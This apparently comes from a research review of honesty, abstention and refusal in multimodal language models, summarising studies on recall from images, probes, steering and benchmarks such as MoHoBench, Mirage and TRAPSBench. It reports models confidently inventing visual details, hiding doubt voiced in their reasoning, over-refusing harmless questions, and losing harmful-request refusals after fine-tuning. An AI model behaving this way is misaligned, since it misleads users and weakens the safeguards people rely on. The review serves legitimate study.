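| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% | 52% | 56% |

Gemma 3 was trained on images and text together from the start, and Qwen2.5-VL had more than four trillion tokens of multimodal training. Venhoff and colleagues think such training teaches a model to identify things early enough for recall to work normally. Some of the loss in the LLaVA rows could also come from damage to the backbone, since the named scores come from the original language model.

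Reasoning before answering helped most models more when they were given a picture than when they were given a name. Once a model has written "this is the Brandenburg Gate", the name is in the sequence as ordinary tokens, and the early layers can process it. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) similarly finds that, in visual tasks generally, models use visual information much better when they can attach a name to it.

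Newer models can still lose a lot of accuracy when a picture replaces the name. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), accuracy on encyclopedic questions about cultural items fell by roughly 8 to 28 points, and GPT-5.2 had the largest drop. However, a model's ability to recall facts from text was only weakly correlated with its ability to recognize the same items in pictures. Much of the drop may therefore come from failing to recognize the item rather than failing to recall facts about it.

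### Failing to see and failing to know

Two studies from 2026 separate these failures and seem to disagree about which is more common. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* tested four models that reason at length before answering, and used another model to read their reasoning. On average, 76.3% of their errors came from mistaking the pictured entity for something else. When the researchers replaced the picture with the correct name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly. Multiplying the two figures suggests that in roughly 65% of all errors, the model had the fact but misidentified the picture.

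In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) found that missing facts were usually the larger problem. They tested four models that answered without long reasoning. On Cohen and colleagues' collection of famous people, landmarks, logos and paintings, the models failed to recognize the entity in 9 to 23% of questions. In about 37%, they recognized it but got the fact wrong even when the question named it. In another 14 to 21%, they recognized the entity but gave the right answer only when the question named it.

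The studies define recognition differently. Vo and colleagues asked models whether a picture showed a named entity, and counted the entity as recognized if the model said yes to the right name and no to three random alternatives. A model can pass this test without being able to produce the name. The reasoning models in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* had to produce the name but could then use it to recall the fact, which would leave recognition as their main source of error.

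Vo and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 12B, so it answered at least 14% of its questions correctly only when given the name. This need not contradict Venhoff and colleagues' test, where it scored 40% whether the subject was named or shown. Vo and colleagues counted the questions that the model got right only with the name, and in an average those could be offset by others it got right only with the image.

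Recognition can also be unstable. Qwen3.5-9B named the entity correctly in all eight attempts for only 693 of 2,264 images. Adding a distinctive detail to a model's reasoning, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, raised recognition by 13.3 points on questions the model sometimes got right. Adding a further general description raised it by only 2.1 points. A single correct identification is therefore weak evidence that the model identifies something as reliably from a picture as from a name.

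Most of these errors are sincere mistakes, but an honest model should also convey how unsure it is of the identification, and models often don't. In a review of 1,000 answers, *VL-Calibration* (2026) found that confident wrong answers came mainly from seeing things wrongly or seeing things that were not there.

### A warning signal the model may not use

A model that recognizes the Gate but can't retrieve the date can abstain only if it has some internal sign that recall has failed. Ashok and colleagues looked for such a sign by training a linear probe on the layer 20 activations of a LLaVA model. They compared the probe with always guessing the more common outcome and with a threshold on perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's own answer was.

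| Questions | Guessing the common outcome | Perplexity | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums with pictured digits | 81.5% | 55.0% | 99.3% |
| Everyday objects | 64.0% | 65.0% | 98.1% |
| Dishes | 66.5% | 67.7% | 94.6% |
| Landmarks | 52.8% | 68.3% | 92.6% |
| OKVQA, a separate test of visual knowledge | 51.3% | 60.2% | 64.3% |

The activations clearly contained information about failure, but little of it showed in the model's confidence in its answers. Landmarks were a partial exception. The output-stage explanation predicts this pattern.

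Ashok and colleagues showed that a developer could use the signal to withhold unreliable answers, but not that the model itself acts on the signal or knows when to withhold an answer. The probe is a separate classifier, and the model was prompted to state an answer directly. The scoring would also have marked "I don't know" as wrong, because it compared each response with the correct answer.

Some of the probe's accuracy may also come from shortcuts like those Seo and colleagues found in text, such as learning which dishes or types of question the model usually gets wrong. The fall to 64.3% when the researchers applied a probe trained on the other pictures to OKVQA is consistent with this. But errors on OKVQA also have more causes, including poor reasoning and missing facts, so a probe for failed recall could not catch them all.

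Vo and colleagues' probes suggest that such a signal is limited. Among recognized entities, activations recorded before the answer predicted whether it would be right (a score of 62.7, against 29.6 for chance). But they barely separated facts the model lacked from facts it could recall when given the name (53.5, against 49.8 for chance). A model with only this information could predict when it was likely to be wrong, but not whether naming the monument first would help.

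### When the picture is a page of text

A model has to identify the subject of a photograph before recalling facts about it, whereas a typed name already identifies the subject. An image of a printed passage removes that difference because it contains the same words as the typed version. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) used such images in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* to test how 13 models weigh new evidence against what they already believe.

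The test used only questions that a model had answered the same way five times from memory. The model then received a passage supporting a different answer, either as typed text or as an image of the text. On the ConflictQA dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted the passage's answer 32 percentage points more often when the passage was an image, and GPT-5.4 did so 11 points more often. Two LLaVA models adopted it less often when it was an image, by 9 and 16 points. For most of the other open models, the difference was less than 7 points.

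Misreading doesn't explain these differences. Three open models, including one of the LLaVA models, transcribed the images almost perfectly, scoring 98.4 to 99.97 out of 100 for overlap with the original text. Lee and colleagues report no transcription score for Claude, but misreading a passage should make a model follow it less often, not more.

Following the passage was not always a mistake, since some of the models' original beliefs were wrong. The problem for honesty is that the models' judgment of what the evidence supports, which is part of their knowledge state, changed with the form of the evidence even though the content was the same. A model that often misread images might reasonably trust them less, but misreading them wouldn't justify trusting them more.

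How software prepares an image may be enough to change this balance. Lee and colleagues measured preference on a scale from −100, for following only typed evidence, to 100, for following only images. On a second dataset, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 9.7. When they resized and divided its images as LLaVA's software does, without changing the model's weights, its score fell to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9. But the smaller images could have been harder to read, so the result doesn't separate trust from legibility.

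### Training a model to say "I don't know"

If a usable signal exists, training might teach the model to act on it. Song, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried this with LLaVA-1.5 in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*. They sampled ten answers to each question about a clear picture and labelled the question "known" if at least 70% were correct. They then trained the model to answer the known questions and say "I don't know" to the rest.

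The truthful rate is the percentage of all test questions on which the model either answered correctly or abstained when the question was unknown. Since 40% of the questions were unknown, a model that always abstained would score 40%. The table shows results for the seven-billion-parameter model with a prompt that invited it to abstain and included two examples.

| Training | Correct answers | Abstentions on unknown questions | Truthful rate |
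|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 12.4% | 57.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 27.6% | 36.8% | 64.4% |
| Preference training (CPO) | 42.8% | 24.5% | 67.3% |

Preference training roughly doubled the abstentions on unknown questions and reduced correct answers by fewer than three points. After supervised fine-tuning, the model abstained far more often, but it also stopped answering many questions it had been getting right. The gains carried over to science questions the models had not trained on, where the best method raised the truthful rate from 56.1% to 63.8%.

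Song and colleagues claim that the trained model recognizes its own limits instead of repeating a learned phrase. As evidence, they force the model to produce the phrase "I don't know" and measure its probability. Before training, the average log-probability was −0.88 on known questions and −0.80 on unknown ones. After a different form of preference training, it was −0.76 and −0.63. The phrase became more likely on both kinds of question, and the gap grew from 0.08 to 0.13.

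This is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The gap existed before training, and most of the increase on unknown questions also occurred on known ones, which suggests that the model became more willing to abstain in general. The researchers also report perplexity, but it adds no independent support because it equals $e^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the average log-probability. They did not examine the model's activations, and the averages don't show how well the phrase's probability separates individual known questions from unknown ones.

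Another difficulty is that the questions labelled "unknown" can include facts the model has stored but can't recall from the picture. Song and colleagues used a second model to select clear pictures, but didn't test whether LLaVA could identify what was in them or recall the fact from a typed name. Training LLaVA to abstain on such questions makes it more cautious, which is better than inventing an answer, but it may also teach the model to disclaim knowledge it has.

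### In memory but out of reach

Attaching an encoder can leave stored facts in place, as the argument claims, since the same model often recalls them once someone supplies the name. But the argument also wrongly assumes that a model that correctly identifies something in a picture can recall those facts just as well as when it is given the name. This is true on average for some models with extensive multimodal training, but not for LLaVA-style models, and even models that do equally well on average may fail to recall particular facts when they see a picture.

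It is still uncertain whether a model's sense of what it knows also carries over from names to pictures. These experiments measured recall, internal signals or abstention, but none compared abstention on named and pictured versions of the same questions. A direct test would make that comparison with "I don't know" as an option. If self-knowledge carries over, the model should abstain more often on pictures when recall fails, and its abstentions should match its errors as closely as they do for names.

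The evidence better fits a narrower prediction, that the model can use its stored knowledge once it has put the name into words. This also makes honesty more like refusal than the argument implies, because video models gave harmful help less often once they had put the evidence into words. In both cases, the backbone can recognize something in a picture and still fail to use what it learned from text.

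## Questions the image or recording cannot answer

A model can recognize a monument in a photograph and recall its date, but the photograph can't show how many people visited that day. The third prediction is that honesty should fail on such questions, because text training never taught the model how far to trust an encoder. Models do fail, often badly, but text-only models make many of the same mistakes. A multimodal model's activations also often contain a sign that evidence is missing, even when the model answers. The encoder is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause.

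### Pictures that don't settle the question

Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MoHoBench*, asked 28 models 12,158 questions about 2,334 pictures. None of the questions can be answered from its picture. Some need outside context, such as why a group of elephants has gathered by the water. Others assume something false about the picture, refer vaguely to "the thing", or ask for an opinion. On average, the models declined to answer only 21.3% of them. The highest rate was 55.3%, for Llama 3.2 Vision 90B, and the lowest was 7.4%, for QVQ-72B-Preview, a model of similar size.

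The average probably makes models look less honest than they are. Zhu and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of five strong models had tried to answer it, which removed many questions that models decline easily. About a third of the questions ask for opinions, and an answer that a scene evokes the interconnectedness of living things isn't an invented fact. Even so, if the models had declined none of the opinion questions, they would have declined an average of only about 32% of the rest.

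To test whether models decline more often when a picture is harder to make out, the researchers degraded 250 of the pictures and repeated 1,000 questions with five models. Random noise generally made the models decline less often. Reducing the contrast, which darkens a picture and hides detail, made some models decline noticeably more often and others slightly less. We'd expect the noise result from a model that can't judge how reliable its vision is. But noise could also reduce refusals by hiding the evidence against a false assumption. For example, to reject a question about a blizzard, a model has to detect that the picture shows no snow.

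Training can raise the refusal rate without improving the judgment behind it. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples of honest refusals raised its refusal rate from 28.9% to 98.9%, with little loss on a general test of visual reasoning. However, the average score for its reasons fell from 7.0 to 3.1 out of 10, where 3 or below means the model gave no reason. The model had learned to decline this kind of question, but not necessarily to work out what was missing.

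### Answers with no image at all

The extreme case of missing evidence is a question about an image that nobody attached. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from visual questions in 20 categories and gave the questions to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model confidently described visual details in more than 60% of cases on average. With the extra instructions that evaluations often include, most models did so 90 to 100% of the time. The invented details included car number plates and medical diagnoses.

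Misleading encoder output can't explain these answers, because there was no image to encode. The models either failed to detect that the image was missing or detected it and answered anyway.

Models also get many such questions right. Across six standard tests, four leading models kept an average of 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy without the images. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays, and it beat the leading multimodal models and the radiologists on held-out questions. The wording of a question evidently reveals a lot about its answer. A correct answer to a visual question is therefore weak evidence that the model used the picture, and an honest model would say when it hadn't.

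GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they didn't mention that the image was missing. It had the same information about the subject both times, so being told about the missing image must have changed how it answered.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a model ignores an image it was given. They labelled an answer image-free if the model gave much the same answer without the image, and grounded if the model instead replied that it needed one. They then found pairs of paraphrased questions about the same image whose answers had opposite labels. On radiology questions, a linear probe on the backbone's activations classified these with 75% accuracy in Ovis2.5-2B and 72% in Qwen3-VL-32B.

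They found no such signal in the encoder or the connector. The design guaranteed this for the paired questions, because both paraphrases came with the same image and these encoders process the image without the question. The result therefore doesn't rule out a fault in the encoder. The activations also covered the model's finished response, so the probe may have relied on cues in the text the model had already written, although a simple classifier given only the words did worse.

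### Matched videos and a score for selective abstention

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, separate good judgment from a habit of declining with 1,404 matched pairs of simulated physics scenes. In each pair, one version can be answered and the other can't. The pairs come in four sets:

- In 202 pairs, a wall hides the outcome in one of the two videos.
- In 500 pairs, the scene is chaotic, like a ball bouncing through pegs, and one video stops before the outcome.
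- In another 202 pairs, both videos show everything, but one question asks for a detail that the video can't reveal.
- In the last 500 pairs, the videos are again identical, but one question contains a false premise, such as "What is the weight of the red color?"

Their score, the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score (PECS), rewards a model for answering when it can and abstaining when it can't:

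$$\text{PECS} = \text{Acc} \times \max(0,\ \text{AbsRec} - \text{FalseAbs})$$

Acc is the share of answerable cases that the model gets right, AbsRec is the share of unanswerable cases on which it abstains, and FalseAbs is the share of answerable cases on which it abstains. The table applies the formula to four invented models.

| Invented model | Acc | AbsRec | FalseAbs | PECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
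| Always answers, and is right whenever it can be | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Always abstains | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Abstains often, with little judgment | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Abstains selectively | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.385 |

A model's PECS can't exceed its accuracy, so a low score may partly reflect weak physical reasoning. A model that got 70% of the answerable cases right and abstained perfectly would score only 0.70.

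Pramono and colleagues tested 16 models, first with a prompt that didn't mention abstention and then with one that told them to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. The table shows seven of them, with rates averaged over the four sets.

| Model | Abstained when unanswerable, no instruction | Same, with instruction | Abstained when answerable, with instruction | PECS, no instruction | PECS, with instruction |
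|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 78% | 4.3% | 0.292 | 0.467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 30% | 86% | 4.9% | 0.197 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 64% | 1.7% | 0.126 | 0.447 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3% | 34% | 0.9% | 0.018 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28% | 39% | 8.9% | 0.142 | 0.155 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 25.6% | 0.160 | 0.215 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B | 35% | 46% | 12.7% | 0.079 | 0.101 |

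The best score without the instruction was 0.292. With the instruction, a different model scored highest, rising from 0.197 to 0.568. In the Gemini and GPT-5 models, the instruction produced many more correct abstentions and few mistaken ones, so these models could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones better than their ordinary answers suggested. Gemma 4 E4B mostly became more reluctant to answer any question.

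The first prompt may have discouraged abstention, because it described the model as part of a robot, called accuracy and efficiency critical, and asked for a final answer. The models also rarely presented their answers as forecasts, which could have been reasonable for a cut-off video. In samples of about 100 failures from each of six models, an AI judge found that 87 to 99% of the responses described something that wasn't in the video. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, gave the exact second at which an unseen object supposedly hit a wall.

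### Is missing visual evidence harder to notice?

The third prediction implies that models should notice a gap in a text more easily than a gap in a video. Pramono and colleagues seem to confirm this. In their original evaluation, the median model caught impossible questions about four times as often as missing visual evidence. The rates they report separately for each set give a median closer to three times. The table shows some of those rates, measured without the instruction to abstain.

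| Model | Outcome behind a wall | Question about an unseeable detail | Video cut off | Question with a false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.1% | 40.8% | 42.7% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.8% | 30.7% | 16.9% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 13.5% | 44.9% | 11.6% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 10.7% | 27.1% | 12.4% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 11.7% | 39.4% | 56.3% | 63.5% |

The comparison changes both the reasoning required and whether the model needs the video. A model can reject a question about the weight of a colour without watching the video, because the mistake is in the wording. The question about the cut-off video is an ordinary one, so the model can abstain correctly only by tracking the ball through the scene and detecting that the video ends before it lands. That task might be just as hard in writing. A fairer test would use a written description of the scene that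 stops before the ball lands, followed by a question about where it ended up.

The questions about unseeable details are a closer match because they are less absurd. The median gap for those scenes was about two in the original evaluation and about three in the separate rates, so the false premises probably don't explain the whole gap. However, these questions may still sound odd enough to prompt caution.

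*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) shows that a question's wording can reveal whether it is answerable. On an earlier test of unanswerable visual questions, a classifier that saw only the questions and answer options could tell whether a question was answerable 90% of the time. For their own collection, VAD-R, He and Chen removed questions whose wording made this easy to predict. The collection has 1,852 questions about unedited photographs, half of them unanswerable, and the same kind of classifier was right on only 48%, about the level of guessing.

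Without those cues, models still rarely abstained unless someone raised the possibility that a question was unanswerable. When asked the questions directly, eight open models abstained on 11.4% of the unanswerable ones, and three closed models on 16.3%. When asked whether each question was answerable, the open models correctly classified 78.0% of the unanswerable ones as unanswerable, and the closed models 94.9%.

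Some of that improvement came from general caution, since the models also called 22.8% and 31.6% of the answerable questions unanswerable. Even with these mistakes subtracted, as in PECS, the difference between the two rates rose from 11 to 55 percentage points in the open models and from 14 to 63 in the closed ones. The models could recognize gaps in what a photograph showed, at least when asked. VAD-R has no written version of the photographs, so it can't show whether such gaps are easier to notice in text.

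### When the evidence is spoken

A recording of someone reading a passage allows a closer comparison with text, since a transcript contains the same words. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2-Audio with a two-part system in which Whisper transcribes the recording and Qwen2.5-7B, a text model, answers from the transcript.

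The first test used synthesized speech and unanswerable questions written by a model. Qwen2-Audio answered 92.5% of these questions. When instructed to say "I don't know", it answered only 17.5% of them, but it also refused 61.7% of the answerable questions. The transcribing system, given the same instruction, answered 2.5% of the unanswerable questions and refused only 6.7% of the answerable ones. The recordings evidently contained enough information to judge which questions could be answered, but Qwen2-Audio seemed unable to use it.

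That conclusion didn't hold for human speech. The next test used recordings of people reading passages, with unanswerable questions that crowdworkers had written to look answerable. The researchers asked the same questions about synthesized speech versions of some of the passages. The table shows how many unanswerable questions each system answered despite the instruction.

| Recording | Unanswerable questions | Qwen2-Audio | Transcribe, then answer |
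|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesized | 40, written by a model | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Synthesized | 126, written by crowdworkers | 78.6% | 11.1% |
| Human, same passages | the same 126 | 72.2% | 65.9% |
| Human, full set | 235, written by crowdworkers | 69.8% | 67.7% |

For Qwen2-Audio, the questions mattered far more than the voice. Changing them while keeping the speech synthesized raised its rate by 61 points, which suggests that the false premises in *TRAPSBench* could matter a lot. The voice made most of the difference for the transcribing system. Whisper made more mistakes with human speech, such as transcribing "Monterey" as "Ontario", and the text model then answered far more questions that it should have declined. It isn't obvious why a garbled transcript would make a model decline less often, but the effect resembles that of adding noise to pictures in *MoHoBench*.

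The two systems also have different backbones, and Qwen2-Audio's is older, so the gap in the first two rows could reflect the backbones as well as how the words reached them. To isolate the effect of sound, researchers would need to give Qwen2-Audio the same passages as typed text. The comparison between voices is more reliable because each system's backbone stays the same.

The transcribing system's text model never received multimodal training. Without the instruction to abstain, the system still answered 64.3% of the crowdworkers' questions from synthesized speech and 87.3% from human speech. The tendency to answer without enough evidence therefore comes partly from text models, and an encoder can't have caused all of it.

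### Asking a model what it is missing

Models might be able to say that they lack something even if they answer. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten models half of the available input, such as only a film's poster or only its plot summary. Each model named the film's genres, predicted what it would say with both inputs, and stated whether it already had enough. The researchers then supplied the missing half.

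For films, the models predicted that their answers would change in a median of 9.6% of cases, but the answers changed in 70.1%. In a second task, which split a driving scene's six camera views into two sets of three, the figures were 1.8% and 28.7%. Actual changes outnumbered predicted ones in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. The models underestimated the effect of missing text as well as missing pictures, so this failure isn't specific to input that comes through an encoder.

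The exact size of the gap depends on the method. Adding a single genre counted as a change, although a looser rule still gave 62.9% for films. The prompt also told models that repeating their answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that reassurance for two models raised the median predicted rate for films from 10.3% to 32.0%.

When a model said that it lacked enough information about a film, its answer later changed in a median of 77.6% of cases. But answers about films changed 70.1% of the time anyway, so these warnings were only slightly better than chance. Warnings about driving scenes were more useful. In the median case, every warning came before a real change, and the models gave warnings for 58.6% of the answers that changed. These figures are rough because there were only 55 driving questions.

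### Signals the models don't act on

The third prediction assumes that models answer because they have no internal signal of missing evidence, while the output-stage explanation assumes that they have one and don't act on it. Probes can help distinguish the two.

Pramono and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-VL-8B and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks an unanswerable case above an answerable one (0.5 is guessing). Within one set of videos, the probes scored perfectly from the first layer, but only because the wall or early ending that made a question unanswerable also changed how the video looked. The researchers therefore trained each probe on one set and tested it on another.

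The best score was 0.91, from a probe trained on videos in which a wall hid the outcome. It was tested on questions with false premises about unaltered videos, so it can't have relied on detecting a wall. Most of the other scores were between 0.64 and 0.88, and the lowest was 0.57. All the scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported whichever layer worked best on the test set.

The probes worked almost as well on the unanswerable cases that the model had answered anyway. Limiting the test to these failures changed average scores by no more than 0.03. Gemma 4 E4B and LLaVA-NeXT-Video also had a signal that carried over between sets. So a model can contain information about missing evidence even while it invents an answer.

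He and Chen found a similar signal in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They computed a direction from the model's activations while it judged whether questions were answerable, then applied that direction to its activations while it answered questions. The direction separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.92 when the model was judging, so asking for a judgment doesn't create the signal. Since VAD-R leaves out questions with obvious cues, wording alone is unlikely to explain the signal.

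For speech, Nesterenko and colleagues tested a narrower question, whether a probe could predict which unanswerable questions Qwen2-Audio would answer before it began to reply. The probe scored 0.773. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers to the same question and measures how much their meanings differ, scored 0.506. That is no better than guessing, because the model usually failed in the same way every time. On 92% of the unanswerable questions, all ten sampled responses got the same verdict.

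The speech result is less secure than it looks. Only 25 of the 235 questions belonged to the smaller class, and the score of 0.773 (95% interval 0.671 to 0.863) was the best from 16 versions of the probe. Every question in the test was unanswerable, so the probe predicted the model's behaviour rather than detecting missing evidence. It may have picked up a plan to answer, or one of the question cues that Seo and colleagues found in text. The probe also used activations from the end of the prompt, while those at the audio positions were not informative.

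### Does the signal control abstention?

To test whether the signal affects behaviour, Pramono and colleagues computed the difference between Qwen3-VL-8B's average activations on unanswerable and answerable cases. They then steered the model by adding this direction to its activations while it handled answerable cases from another set, using the prompt that allowed it to say "I don't know". They also report separate tests on the set each direction came from. The table shows how often the model wrongly abstained at the highest steering strength.

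| Source of the direction | Answerable chaotic scenes (18% before) | Answerable wall scenes (0% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome behind a wall | 90% | 46% |
| Question about an unseeable detail | 100% | 48% |
| Video cut off | 70% | 2% |
| Question with a false premise | 96% | 4% |

Directions from impossible questions worked on ordinary questions about videos, and in the chaotic scenes they worked better than the direction from the cut-off videos. The model therefore seems to use some of the same internal mechanisms whether the problem is in the question or in the video. This weakens the third prediction's assumption that practice with text doesn't carry over.

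Pramono and colleagues conclude that hidden outcomes produce a general signal that evidence is missing, while cut-off videos produce a more specific one. They point out that the wall direction reached 90% on chaotic scenes, while the cut-off direction reached only 2% on wall scenes. This contrast exaggerates the difference because every direction worked better on chaotic scenes. It is fairer to compare directions on the same scenes. On wall scenes, the two directions from wall scenes reached 46 and 48%, and the two from chaotic scenes reached 2 and 4%, so the first two do seem more general. The low figures also show that the size of the push alone doesn't make the model abstain.

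The pattern was similar in Gemma and weaker in LLaVA. The angles between the directions differed across all three models, so models probably don't all learn the same arrangement.

A direction that makes a model abstain on questions it could answer might represent hedging in general rather than missing evidence, much as directions for many kinds of refusal make text models decline everything. Subtracting the direction is a better test because it acts on abstentions the model produced by itself. Without steering, Qwen abstained on 76% of the cut-off videos, and subtracting the wall direction reduced this to zero. Subtraction can therefore override the model's normal abstentions, but as the researchers acknowledge, this doesn't prove that those abstentions depend on the direction.

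### How far the output stage explains the failure

The probe results fit the output-stage explanation, as does the effect of telling a model that it may abstain. When the prompt allowed abstention, steering Qwen toward abstaining raised its abstentions on answerable cases from 11% to 54%. When the prompt didn't mention abstention, the same steering raised them only from 0% to 1%, but steering in the opposite direction still reduced abstentions on unanswerable cases from 10% to 4%. In Qwen, then, a prompt that doesn't mention abstention seems to block it while leaving the signal in place. This effect was weaker in Gemma and absent in LLaVA, where steering raised abstention to 50% without any permission in the prompt.

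Models that reason before they answer sometimes show the same gap in their own words. In 17 to 24% of the failures that Pramono and colleagues sampled from three such models, the model expressed doubt in its reasoning but not in its final answer. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL expressed doubt most often, yet it abstained less than the version that didn't reason. But reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, raising its abstentions by 4 to 13 points.

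Two attempts to fix the problem help test whether the model lacks the signal or fails to act on it. He and Chen first trained a model to make its internal signal during ordinary answering more like the one it had when judging whether a question could be answered. This hardly changed its behaviour. They then trained it to choose explicitly between answering and abstaining before it wrote anything else, and to follow that choice. Its correct decisions on VAD-R rose from 56.7% to 86.3% in the three-billion-parameter model and from 59.3% to 88.7% in the seven-billion one. If the model had lacked the signal, the first method should have helped more. But the second method also gave the model labelled examples and written reasons, so it may have improved the signal too.

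However, *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) lists several earlier studies in which directions found by probes had no causal effect, including one by Roy and colleagues on hallucination. Similarly, in the paper's own safety experiments, standard methods could detect harmful combinations of a picture and a request with an AUROC of up to 0.99, but removing the directions they found either left refusals intact or made the model incoherent. The steering results in *TRAPSBench* are therefore stronger evidence than its probe scores or the speech probe, which nobody has tested by steering.

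Even where the signal affects abstention, it is imperfect. A probe trained on hidden outcomes scored only 0.76 on cut-off videos, so a model that acted on that signal perfectly would still make many mistakes. The encoder and the difficulty of the question may both contribute to this weakness. To separate the two, researchers could remove one fact from a passage, present the passage as typed text, as a picture of the page and as a recording, and compare how well the same model's activations show that the fact is missing in each format.

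## Text-only behaviour and confidence after multimodal training

When a user sends a multimodal model only typed text, the encoder plays no part, so any difference in behaviour from the original language model must come from changes to the backbone's weights. The evidence supports the fourth prediction, that text-only behaviour survives unless those weights change. Vision-language models with trained backbones refuse fewer typed harmful requests than their original language models, and LLaVA's confidence became much less reliable. But refusal and honesty don't always decline together, as they should if the common-damage explanation is right, and confidence also goes wrong when only the input changes and the model's weights stay the same.

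### What freezing protects

In *Symbiotic Architecture for Post-Hoc Audio Extension of Frozen Language Models*, Kubo, Sun and Tang (2026) attached the same audio encoder to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, with and without training the backbone. Training the backbone on audio cut its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 57.8% to 2.0%. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how a passage continues, fell from 47.3% to 38.2%. The frozen backbone kept its original scores.

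This is an extreme case. The backbone was tiny, speech transcription made up 90% of the training mix, and the researchers didn't include text tasks, which developers often add to prevent such losses. They also measured ability, not refusal or honesty. But the experiment shows why developers don't simply freeze the backbone. With a frozen backbone and an ordinary connector, the model got 62.6% of questions about sounds wrong, compared with 45.4% when the backbone was trained. Kubo and colleagues reduced the 62.6% error rate to 47.1% with a larger module that writes audio information directly into the backbone's short-term memory at every layer.

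Freezing also has to include the table that assigns a vector to each text token. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) describes an early training stage in which the rest of the language model was frozen. With the text vectors frozen too, the model scored 78.9 on one text benchmark. When the developers let those vectors change, it scored 59.7, even though they gave text extra weight in training.

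### Typed requests before and after visual training

The most direct evidence on refusal is in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024). They gave the same typed prompts, with no image, to three vision-language models and to the language models they were built on. They didn't include a version with a frozen backbone, but the original language models can stand in for one, since a model with a frozen backbone would answer typed prompts exactly as the original does.

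They used AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions, and XSTest, which mixes 200 unsafe questions with 250 harmless ones that sound unsafe, such as how to shoot a photo. They counted a prompt as answered if the response contained no stock refusal phrase. The last column of the table is calculated from the two XSTest columns.

| Model | AdvBench answered | Unsafe XSTest answered | Harmless XSTest answered | Separation |
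|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.3% | 9.5% | 74.0% | 1.95 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.5% | 26.5% | 91.2% | 1.98 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.4% | 5.5% | 75.2% | 2.28 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.1% | 10.0% | 85.2% | 2.33 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 68.4% | 2.36 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.0% | 16.5% | 88.8% | 2.19 |

All three vision-language models answered more unsafe questions than their language models did, but they also answered more harmless ones. In terms of signals and rules, either the harm signal had weakened or the threshold for refusing had risen. A standard measure from signal detection theory can help separate the two:

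$$d' = z(\text{share of unsafe questions refused}) - z(\text{share of harmless questions refused})$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If the harm signal is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of question, $d'$ is the distance between the two averages, regardless of the threshold. $d'$ barely changed in the LLaVA models, and its drop in MiniGPT-v2 is within the sampling error for a test of this size. Visual training seems to have made these models more likely to answer any question, without making them worse at distinguishing unsafe questions from harmless ones.

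This fits the output-stage explanation, in which the rule changes but the harm signal survives. If training had weakened the signal, the separation should have shrunk. The calculation relies on one test and on counting refusal phrases, so it can't show what happened to the signal inside the models. Training also lowered the combined score for language ability and helpfulness, from 55.5 for Vicuna to 49.0 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

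Part of the decline came from harmful material in the training data. Zong and colleagues used a safety classifier to find 247 harmful examples in LLaVA's data, then retrained the models without them. The smaller model still answered 22.5% of the unsafe XSTest questions, so most of its decline remained. The larger model's rate fell from 10.0% to 6.5%, close to Vicuna's 5.5%.

Further training on ordinary text, without images, can also weaken a model's refusal of typed requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that one pass through Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised Llama 2 Chat 7B's rate of highly harmful responses from 0.3% to 16.1%. Weaker refusal can therefore be a side effect of almost any further training, as the common-damage explanation holds.

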